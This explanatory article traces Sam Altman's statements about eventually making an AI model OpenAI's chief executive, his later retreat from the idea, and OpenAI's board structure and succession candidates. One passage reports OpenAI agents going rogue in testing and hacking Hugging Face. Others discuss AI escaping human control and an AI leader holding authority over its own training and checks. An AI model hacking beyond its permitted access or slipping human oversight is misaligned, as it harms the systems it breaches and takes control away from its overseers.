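# Sam Altman's plan to hand OpenAI to an AI model

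## What Altman told Forbes in February 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Forbes in a profile published on 3 February 2026 that he eventually wants to hand the leadership of the company to an AI model. He reasoned that because OpenAI is trying to build AI that can run companies, it should be the first company to let such a system run it. The press soon called the remark a succession plan. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025) had covered an earlier interview in which he floated the idea. By August 2026 he was expressing a different view, which TechRadar reported under the headline *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

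Richard Nieva, a senior writer at Forbes, wrote the profile, which ran online as "Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future" and in print as "The Alchemist of AI". He interviewed Altman twice in person at OpenAI's offices and spoke to people who know him, according to Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026), an unsigned summary of a Forbes video about the piece. Besides discussing succession, Altman answered Elon Musk's attacks on OpenAI and said he had no major professional ambitions outside the company. He described President Trump as easy to work with on AI, though he saw "some opposition" between Trump's job of making America win and OpenAI's mission to serve all of humanity.

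Few of the published words about the handover are certainly Altman's own. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes two sentences from him: "I would never stand in the way of that" and "I should be the most willing to do that". Agarwal paraphrases the intention itself, that Altman ultimately wants an AI system to lead OpenAI. *Sam Altman’s OpenAI succession plan*, in the newsletter The Rundown AI, puts the phrase "hand off the company to an AI model" in quotation marks, but it is unclear whether the words are Altman's or Nieva's. On their own, the two quoted sentences commit Altman to less than the headlines did. He would not obstruct a handover, and he thinks he should be the most willing to accept one, but he could mean both without having arranged anything.

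The paraphrases also differ on how far the argument goes. In Agarwal's version, OpenAI should be "no exception" once AI can run companies, while in The Rundown AI's it should be first in line. Consistency is enough to support the weaker version, since people would ask why a company that sells AI managers to others refuses one itself. Going first needs a further reason, and Stellar Moments suggests that a company managed by its own creation would be the ultimate proof of concept. But OpenAI might sensibly go last, because it also trains and tests its models. An AI system in charge there would have authority over its own training and over the staff who check it, which an AI system running a shipping line would not.

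### OpenAI, its board and its chief executive

Altman, Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. In *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues*, an interview about the restructuring that created this arrangement, the investor Brad Gerstner put the nonprofit's OpenAI stock at $130 billion.

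A chief executive runs a company from day to day, which includes setting strategy, choosing senior managers, deciding where the money goes and answering for the results. The board of directors has final authority over the company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a video call on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The blog essay *Sam Altman* (2026) recounts that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the dismissal one minute before the public did. Altman returned to the job within days.

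Altman cannot hand over OpenAI on his own, because the board appoints the CEO and, as Stellar Moments notes, he owned none of the company when the profile appeared. He can recommend a successor, prepare the company for one and step aside.

### The statement beside an ordinary succession plan

Companies plan for succession because chief executives leave often, and sometimes without warning. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Eyeing a Career in Farming?* cites a Harvard Law School study in which median tenure at the large American companies of the S&P 500 index fell from six years in 2013 to 4.8 in 2022. The plans vary, but most have the same core:

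- an emergency stand-in, who can take charge the same day if the chief executive dies, falls ill or loses the job;
- candidates, usually senior managers, whom the company grooms by giving them larger responsibilities while the directors watch how they cope;
- criteria for the job, agreed before anyone argues about names;
- a decision by the board, normally with a date and a period of overlap between the old chief executive and the new one.

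Altman's statement comes closest to an ordinary succession plan in identifying a candidate, but it is vague even there, referring only to "an AI model" of some future kind. Agarwal, The Rundown AI and Stellar Moments do not name a particular system or describe any preparation for the role, which for an AI might mean running one department's budget for a year under a human manager. OpenAI releases new models every few months, so a board that appointed one would have to decide whether the job passed automatically to the next version or each version needed a new appointment.

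One loose criterion for the handover is that the system must be powerful enough to run companies, but none of the three accounts describes a test for this or identifies who would judge the result. They also give no date. Agarwal uses the word "ultimately", and Stellar Moments uses "eventually".

The plan has no emergency stand-in, which is its most practical gap for OpenAI. If Altman left before any model was fit for the job, a person would have to take over. The handover to AI would then depend on whether that person shared his view, since Altman's promise not to stand in the way does not bind anyone else.

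The accounts mention no board resolution either. Altman spoke about his own willingness to hand over the company, so his remarks to Forbes are better described as a preference, with an argument for it, than as a plan. His willingness has some value, since a chief executive who refuses to leave can delay a succession for years, but it removes only one obstacle.

### Why the plan depends on AGI

Altman reasons that the time for a handover comes with artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no settled meaning. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others use it more loosely for AI that surpasses human thinking in general.

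In the same profile, Altman told Nieva, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," a remark that Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) reproduces. A few days later he withdrew the claim. He said he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that reaching AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he didn't think it would take a big one.

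If Altman's first remark was literally true, the main condition for a handover was close to being met in February 2026, and OpenAI's directors should already have been working on tests and safeguards. If the second was right, the handover still depended on an unknown number of future inventions. Altman moved from one position to the other within days, with no reported change in the technology.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected the claim, The Rundown AI reported. A third-hand summary, *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*, quotes him as saying "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI." His disagreement is striking because few outsiders knew OpenAI's work better than Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, but he was not neutral. In 2025 he had already dismissed self-declared AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according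 to The Decoder, which also noted that the two companies' deal at the time tied AGI to reaching $100 billion in profits. Both companies had therefore had a financial stake in how AGI was defined. A plan to hand over OpenAI "when we have AGI" would have needed someone else to decide when that was.

Even an undisputed AGI might not be able to do Altman's job. A system could satisfy the charter by outperforming people at *most* economically valuable work and still be worse than a good human at running a large company. On the Big Technology Podcast, Altman included the chief executive's job in a "candidate definition" of superintelligence, the usual name for AI far beyond the best human minds. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* gives the definition as a system that does a better job as president of the United States, as chief executive of a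 major company or as head of a very large laboratory than any person can, "even with the assistance of AI". This is a considerably higher bar, because the system has to beat a capable human who is already using AI.

About two weeks after the profile appeared, Altman drew the same connection at a summit in New Delhi. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that superintelligence would at some point be better at running a major company "than any executive, certainly me", and that early versions of it might be only a couple of years away. This was the closest he came to giving a timetable that month. It would put the first candidates at about 2028, though the earliest versions might not yet be able to outperform an executive. On the same trip he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

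"Able to run a company" could mean competent, better than the available human candidates, or better than any human with AI help. Altman's words to Forbes fit all three thresholds, so a board would have to choose between them. The first might be met years before the last.

OpenAI did later announce something like AGI. When it released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that when journalists asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had also used the word "spiritual" in February. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which seems right at least where succession is concerned, since Altman stayed in his post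 after the announcement.

By then he was also citing a constraint that was absent from his February argument. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had gone rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) he said he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. He was talking about releasing models, but the constraint applies even more strongly to putting one in charge of the company. His argument to Forbes for the handover rested on capability alone, as if a system able to do the job could also be trusted with it.

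### How people took it

Nieva, who had sat across from Altman, said in the Forbes video that he "seemed dead serious", and added that it "could also be hubris, which he has certainly shown in the past". The two judgements are compatible, because people who are overconfident about what they can build are usually sincere. Nieva's impression is decent evidence that Altman was not joking, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI could carry the idea out.

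Other commentators treated the remark mainly as a clue to Altman's character. The Rundown AI called the profile a "masterclass" in making headlines and doubted whether OpenAI could keep up with his claims, while some employees privately worried that the company was doing "too much too quickly". Stellar Moments saw either the most selfless vision in technology or "the most audacious branding exercise", and found the incentive odd, since Altman comes closer to making himself obsolete as OpenAI's models improve. Improve the News' *Altman Says AI Could Eventually Replace Him as OpenAI CEO* (2026) set out a favourable and a hostile reading, both written by the site. In the favourable one, his willingness to step aside shows that he puts the technology before his ego. In the hostile one, he chases trends, with stakes in more than 400 companies and a failed wearable device, the Humane AI Pin, among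 the products he has backed. The hostile reading hardly discusses the idea of an AI chief executive.

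## Whether Altman still holds the plan

Altman no longer argues for an AI chief executive. In October 2025 he thought OpenAI should be ashamed if it did not have the first one, and in February 2026 he told Forbes he planned to eventually hand the company to an AI model. By July he was saying people did not want AI in the job, and in November he reportedly called giving AI control a "terrible idea".

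The press has mostly treated this as one opinion that he reversed. His statements contain three separate claims, though, and he has not treated them alike:

- **Ability:** an AI system will be able to run a company at least as well as a person.
- **Desirability:** a system with that ability should get the job.
- **Decision:** OpenAI has resolved to give it the job.

Someone can believe that AI will outperform every living executive and still want a human in charge, perhaps because they trust a human more.

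### The Cowen interview, October 2025

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman before a conference audience in Berkeley on 17 October 2025. Cowen released the recording in November, as Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (2025) shows, so later reports date the remarks to that month. The transcript is in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

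Cowen asked how an organisation should restructure itself around a much better model. Altman said "shame on me" if OpenAI was not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". Cowen assumed that he meant parts of the company, such as the finance department. "No, the whole thing," Altman said, adding a moment later that OpenAI should get there "eventually".

Altman called the idea a thought experiment. He would ask what had to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he did, which "clearly will happen someday", and then work backwards to the obstacles, which he found useful for designing the organisation. The exercise alone doesn't commit anyone to a handover, because a company could clear every obstacle and still keep a human chief executive. But Altman also asked how OpenAI could make this happen sooner, and people don't usually say "shame on me" about a neutral forecast. In October 2025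 he was claiming both that an AI would be able to run OpenAI and that this would be desirable.

When Cowen asked how long it would take before AI did 85 percent of the work of running a significant division, Altman said "some small single-digit number of years". If that means two to four years, AI would reach that level between late 2027 and late 2029. Altman gave no date for the whole company and instead asked Cowen for one.

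Cowen thought the chief executive's job would be hard to automate because its public side keeps growing. Altman replied that he might stay on for the public appearances while the AI did the rest, which he described as "actually making the good decisions, figuring out what to do".

Altman expected acceptance to take longer than the technology, perhaps much longer, both in society and among OpenAI's own staff. He said that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, "even if they shouldn't, even if that's irrational", and that a patient may want the human doctor even when the AI doctor is better.

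Two of his other answers fit poorly with the ambition. Cowen asked how far OpenAI was from having AI agents handle its internal messages and documents, and Altman said "very far", because the company had not tried. A company seriously preparing for AI management would probably have started with its own office software. Altman also did not expect GPT-6, which had not yet been released, to have the intangible knowledge that OpenAI needs when it deals with foreign governments, so the company would keep bringing in human experts for that.

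### New Delhi and the months after it

Altman spoke only about ability when he said in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would outdo any executive, himself included. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he also made a forecast, qualified with "if we are right", that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, that would be little evidence that AI could do a chief executive's job, since a vast amount of machine reasoning could go into writing software and answering homework questions without any system being fit to run a company.

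A month later, Altman foresaw a point at which chief executives, presidents and leading scientists could not do their work without relying heavily on AI, according to Fortune (2026). They would not be replaced, but keeping their posts would matter less if they could not judge the AI's advice. A chief executive who cannot tell good advice from bad, and approves nearly all of it, has handed over most of the decisions.

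### The June post

The first clear shift in tone came on 8 June 2026, seven weeks before the podcast that made the news. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plans in *Built for broad benefit*, published on its website (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote. "It would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous." The blogger Reece (2026) quoted the passage and thought it "a little new" for OpenAI. *Built for broad benefit* also says that AI should help people pursue their goals and "not become untethered from them".

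Westfield's *Sam Altman Said Automating Everything Will Be ‘Dangerous’* (2026) reports that the post also described what people would still do. They would choose the direction, weigh competing aims, use their judgment, supply the values and answer for the result. Altman and Pachocki were writing about human work in general, but the description also fits a chief executive's job quite well. The post left decisions to people, whereas eight months earlier Altman had wanted to give them to the AI and keep the public appearances for himself.

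OpenAI changed one of its targets at the same time. In autumn 2025 it had aimed to build an AI system that could conduct research fully autonomously by March 2028. In June it instead described a "tandem" of people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Unlike the idea of an AI chief executive, the research target was an official company goal with a deadline. The retreat from it is better evidence of a change inside the company than anything Altman said in an interview, because the target was also the closest OpenAI had come to committing to let AI run a major part of its work.

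### What he withdrew in July

On 28 July 2026 Altman said on *Invest Like the Best*, a podcast hosted by the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy, that people want to know who answers for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO". The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* relays these remarks from Business Insider's report of the episode.

The remark was probably an aside. The show notes for Invest Like the Best list no segment on AI chief executives, but they list about three minutes on AI and jobs, where it would fit.

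Part of his explanation was that people prefer other people to AI. He said he would rather deal with a person than an AI "for almost everything", and that someone who reads a novel wants to know about its author. He also said the world might need a new word for "the kind of judgment that people are very good at" and AI systems seem to "really deeply struggle with".

The Next Web called this the opposite of his earlier view. He did reverse his position on whether having an AI in charge would be desirable, but he relied on nearly the same fact both times. In October he predicted that people would not want an AI in charge, but he considered their distrust irrational and expected it to delay a good outcome. In July he treated the same reluctance as a reason to keep a human in charge.

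The wish for a responsible person is a better reason than the comparison with novels. Few customers care who runs the company that makes their software until something goes wrong. Directors, regulators and investors do care, because they need someone they can question, and dismiss if the answers are bad.

The need for accountability would not by itself rule out the arrangement Altman had sketched to Cowen, in which an AI makes the decisions and Altman answers for them in public. Only the point about judgment counts against that arrangement, because a human spokesman does not make a system with bad judgment any safer. That point concerns present systems. Altman did not say that AI would never acquire this judgment, and he did not take back his promise to Forbes not to stand in the way.

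Other parts of the episode suggest that he expected AI to keep closing the gap. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by the Chinese financial journalist 龙, reports him as saying that AGI was very close and that he found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, could not do. The two he listed were learning continually as it worked and carrying out complicated physical tasks by itself. The first would matter a good deal in a chief executive, who has to learn from how earlier decisions turned out. He also wanted a personal AI that would listen to his meetings, read his documents and keep thinking overnight, so that it could present new ideas in the morning.

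OpenAI's own staff provide some support for the claim that people prefer people. Many of them connect ChatGPT to Slack, the company's messaging system. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says employees "really don't like" it when a colleague's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the colleague asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). These employees chose to build AI for a living, so the public may well be less welcoming. But a request from a colleague's software is a small irritation, and it might be a poor guide to how people would feel about an AI manager that was good at the job.

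### From the chief executive's job to control of the future

After July, Altman talked less about who runs companies and more about who controls AI. Most of his later statements were not about succession, so they may not show whether he still holds the plan.

The best-known statement comes from Altman's interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August: "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future." *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that his main worry there was that a handful of companies would decide how AI changes society. He also feared that AI could escape human control, and that people frightened by this would accept too much concentration of power in exchange for safety. These fears don't imply a view about AI chief executives, but putting an AI in charge of OpenAI would worsen both the concentration of power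 and the risk of losing control, because one system, belonging to one company, would direct the development of its own successors.

Altman also told Senra that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected rapid disruption, especially of software businesses, but had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He gave himself as an example. *Sam Altman*, by the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts that he still opened his emails, copied and pasted text and kept to-do lists as he had for twenty years, although he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By the end of September he was delegating some work to AI, though it was work that an assistant would normally do. CEOInterviews.AI's profile, *Sam Altman*, describes how his Dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, sorted the problems that reached him each morning and passed on only the urgent ones.

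Altman spoke more firmly about safety over the autumn. In September he said that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He told the UN Security Council that people must keep control of critical decisions, above all military and nuclear ones. In October he and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, discussed why containing superhuman models remains an unsolved problem (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, 2026).

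Altman made his strongest statement in an interview with the New York Times on 18 November, when he said that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. He thought that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that people in Silicon Valley increasingly considered or even advocated handing it over. He and Brockman differed over how large the risks were and what to do about them. He also said that OpenAI could succeed without either of them.

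EconoTimes quotes only those two words directly, and "control" in its account means control over humanity's future. Altman could say that this doesn't include control of OpenAI, provided a human board could overrule the AI and dismiss it, because the AI would then be an employee. That defence would work well enough for a supermarket chain, but it is much weaker for a company that builds the most capable AI systems in the world, because whoever runs the company decides how to train the next model and how carefully to check it. Anyone who thinks that giving AI control is a terrible idea should be very reluctant to begin by letting one run OpenAI.

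### What he has kept, dropped and never claimed

| Claim | October 2025 to March 2026 | June to November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | An AI will "clearly" run OpenAI better than he does "someday" | AGI is very close, but AI still struggles with a kind of judgment | Kept, with a reservation |
| Desirability | OpenAI should be first, and he should be the most willing to hand over | People do not want an AI chief executive, and giving AI control is a "terrible idea" | Dropped |
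| Decision | A thought experiment, then a personal intention | No announcement by OpenAI | Never made |

The entry for ability is the least certain. Altman's remark about judgment might mean that he now expects AI to be unable to do the top job for a long time, which would be a large retreat from what he said in New Delhi. More likely, he was describing current models. A month later, talking with Senra, he blamed slow change on human and economic habit and downplayed any lack of intelligence in the models.

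Altman had expressed a preference to Forbes, but he did not announce a decision in any of these interviews. He therefore had no company policy to cancel in July, and OpenAI's silence since then is not a sign that one still exists.

### Why he changed

The Next Web raised the possibility that the new message was simply convenient. Altman sells AI to a public that blames it for lost jobs and feeds full of machine-made content, so it helps him to say that people remain irreplaceable. The timing of the June post gives this some support. As Tech Jack Solutions noted, it appeared two weeks after OpenAI confidentially filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Prospective shareholders would presumably want reassurance that a person is running the company.

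But Altman also had something to gain from the earlier message, because a chief executive who says his product will soon be good enough to replace him is advertising it. The share sale also explains his later statements poorly, because by the autumn he was calling a 2026 flotation "ill-advised" while his warnings about control grew stronger. Self-interest probably influenced what he chose to emphasise, but it cannot show which position he believed, since he stood to gain from both.

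Another possible explanation for the shift is the Hugging Face hack, which came to light inside OpenAI only days before Altman discussed it on the July podcast. He told O'Shaughnessy that no safety incident had affected him more strongly, and that AI development might have to slow down. The hack could explain why his language hardened from August onwards, but not how the shift began, because he and Pachocki had published their warning against automating everything in June. In the quotations Business Insider took from the episode, he rejected an AI chief executive because of what people want and what AI does badly, and did not cite the hack as a reason.

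Altman may also simply have changed his mind. He repeated the new view to investors, diplomats and newspaper readers for more than five months, and during that time he admitted other mistaken forecasts, including those about jobs and the speed of disruption. He had already voiced some of the doubts in October 2025, when he predicted public distrust and said that GPT-6 would lack certain intangibles. But in the published quotations he does not explain what was wrong with his earlier argument, and in February he had reversed himself on AGI within days.

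The evidence best fits a real but gradual change in Altman's view that began before the summer's incidents and became firmer because of them. How long it lasts may depend on which of his reasons matters most to him. Public distrust could fade as people get used to AI, and a better model could close the gap in judgment, in which case he would have little left to object to. His November reason is more durable, because a more capable AI would make a loss of control more dangerous.

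## Who chooses OpenAI's chief executive, and who could follow Altman now

Altman cannot decide alone who succeeds him as chief executive. The directors of OpenAI Group PBC appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the OpenAI Foundation chooses those directors. A founder who owns most of a company's voting shares can often impose a successor, because directors who object may lose their seats, but Altman had no shares in OpenAI when he spoke to Forbes and has only one vote on its board.

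### How the Foundation controls the company

This arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI announced the result of nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace directors at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its own directors fill vacancies on its board.

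The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. This control does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, so an investor who owned more of the company still could not appoint a director. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

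Someone other than the Foundation may be able to remove the Group directors who chose a chief executive, though only the Foundation can appoint their replacements. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, notes that the Foundation's right to fire Group directors is "non-exclusive". The documents from both states fit that reading, because they give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. They do not identify who else can remove directors.

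Two boards might seem to provide two independent checks, but they have almost the same members. The eight Foundation directors listed after the restructuring were:

- Bret Taylor, the chair, who also runs the AI start-up Sierra
- Adam D'Angelo
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann
- Zico Kolter
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi
- Nicole Seligman
- Altman himself

All of them except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since added two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. It has added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its own board only. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the Group's board.

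If the Group's board refused to dismiss a failing chief executive, the Foundation could replace that board, but nine of the eleven people making that decision would be the directors who had just refused. The Foundation also has little leadership of its own. Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by mid-2026.

Altman has little formal say in who succeeds him. California's memorandum requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, meaning they cannot be employees or managers. Only independent directors may sit on the nominating and governance committee, and committees of this kind usually prepare a succession.

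### What the attorneys general required

Delaware law makes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. Both agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments, which appear in California's memorandum and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of them bear on who runs the company:

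- On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- At least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must stay off the Group's board. Christiano's appointment supplies the second.
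- Delaware receives advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".
- California receives at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

Neither state's attorney general asked for notice of a new chief executive, so the Group's board could probably replace Altman with another person in an afternoon without telling them first.

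Appointing an AI system would be harder, even if the law allows one to hold the office. California's memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security, and the committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops and deploys models. Putting a model in charge of the company is a deployment in the ordinary sense of the word, so the appointment would very likely fall within that remit, though OpenAI could argue that an internal appointment is not a release.

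If the committee did have authority, it could block the appointment. The Group's directors would also have to consider only the mission, so they couldn't rely on the most obvious commercial arguments for an AI chief executive, such as lower costs, faster decisions or the publicity of being first. Delaware could reasonably expect advance notice of the change.

Christiano joined the committee as well as the board. In its announcement, the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and as someone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. He attends the Group's board only as an observer, so he cannot vote on who becomes chief executive. His seat on the committee might give him more say over an AI candidate than over a human one.

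These powers are useful only if directors are willing to use them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a little unfair to the directors who tried to impose their judgment on the company in November 2023 by dismissing Altman.

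### November 2023

The nonprofit's board then had six members, and it controlled the business directly. Four of them voted to dismiss Altman: D'Angelo; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chair. Over the next five days the directors appointed two interim chief executives and then agreed to take Altman back:

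- **Friday 17 November.** The board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who had lost the chair, resigned within hours, as Giles (2023), in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*, reported that evening.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.
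- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board.

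The signatures of Murati and Sutskever are surprising, because Murati had told the directors about problems with Altman's management and Sutskever had delivered the news of the dismissal himself. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's account based on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever later testified that he had expected OpenAI to be destroyed if Altman stayed away, so he may have signed while still believing that the dismissal was justified.

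The letter is an imperfect measure of loyalty, because employees had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. It paused the deal after the dismissal and indicated that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Colleagues also pressured some employees who hesitated to sign. Even so, a threat to resign works whatever the motive, and this one was credible because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs.

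The board used its legal powers to dismiss Altman and then to appoint two replacements in three days. But it could not make employees work for a replacement, make Thrive buy the shares or stop Microsoft from hiring the staff. OpenAI was worth little without its researchers and the computing power that Microsoft supplied, so the researchers and Microsoft could effectively veto the board's choice of chief executive.

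The directors also made the veto easier to use. They gave Microsoft, their largest partner, almost no warning, published only a vague reason and had no permanent successor ready. They might have prevailed if they had lined up a respected candidate, briefed Microsoft and explained their decision to the staff. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's board could not remove Altman without preparation, but weaker evidence that it could never remove him.

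Altman came back in a stronger position than before. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board, which Altman had proposed to Microsoft's chief executive in a text message during the negotiations. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024. In *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, Hayden Field of The Verge argues that Altman "cleaned out the board" and now has supporters around him. That may be too strong, because the board has grown and changed since then, but its members know that most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats.

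Employees could threaten to quit over an AI chief executive, as they did in 2023, and they might well want to. They had the leverage to override the board then because they were very hard to replace. But an AI system good enough to run OpenAI could probably also do much of its research and engineering, so employees may have much less leverage by the time a handover to AI is practical.

### The candidates who left

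In 2023 OpenAI had an experienced executive, Murati, who could take charge immediately. She has since left to found Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the eleven original founders remained by September 2024.

OpenAI then lost most of its next generation of senior managers in 2026. Fidji Simo was the most obvious candidate to succeed Altman, because she was his deputy and had already run a listed company, the grocery delivery business Instacart. Brad Lightcap had been at OpenAI since 2018 and had served as finance chief and chief operating officer (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, had run the messaging company Slack.

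| Executive | Last position | Departure | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Head of applications, later retitled head of "AGI deployment" | Went on medical leave, then stepped down in July; remains an adviser | Brockman |
| Brad Lightcap | Special projects, after giving up the chief operating officer's job in April | Announced in August | Dresser took on his operating duties in April |
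| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | August, after eight months | Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz, took the revenue job; some operating duties went to Brockman |

People close to the company disagree about what the departures mean. A source told Axios that OpenAI was clearing out underperforming leaders and should have done so long before (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Field thought so many exits in such a short time looked bad, whatever the reasons. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh saw them as a deliberate reorganisation into a company with "one operator" (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

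OpenAI's directors have few experienced managers left to prepare to succeed Altman. Rajic and anyone else who joined in 2026 will need time to show how they perform.

Several people who might have examined an AI candidate have also left. Axios listed the heads of safety systems and ethics among the year's departures, along with the chief futurist, who had previously led the mission alignment team.

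### Greg Brockman

Brockman gained the most from these exits. The Verge's *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now* (August 2026) reported that he had "quietly amassed power" while other executives left. He took over product development when Simo went on leave, and a later reorganisation gave him nearly all the commercial side. When Simo's departure became permanent in July, OpenAI confirmed that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure*, 2026). By late August he was responsible for consumer and business products, the coding agent Codex, infrastructure, advertising and data science, and he reported only to Altman.

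Altman has kept responsibility for the company's long-term direction, its research and its preparations for a stock market listing. Brockman does much of a chief executive's daily work, including some of the hiring and firing. He phoned Dresser to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. In September he was also the public face of the GPT-6 Astra launch, a role Altman might have been expected to take (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

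If Altman fell ill or chose to leave, Brockman would be the natural stand-in. He co-founded OpenAI, knows the technology and already manages most of the company, so he could take over the same day with little disruption.

If the board dismissed Altman, Brockman would be a much less reliable choice. He resigned within hours the last time it did so, and Field thinks this loyalty is why Altman trusts him with so much now. Directors who wanted to remove Altman would have to expect to lose Brockman too, who runs nearly every part of the business. Brockman's growing role has therefore made OpenAI better prepared for Altman to leave voluntarily, but it has probably also made it harder for the board to replace him against his will.

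Brockman told CNBC in August that he and Altman were both constants at OpenAI, and that the company was resilient because it had worked under different sets of leaders. His remarks may reassure customers about the departures, but they are less reassuring about succession because they imply that the company's stability depends on the two people a succession plan would have to replace.

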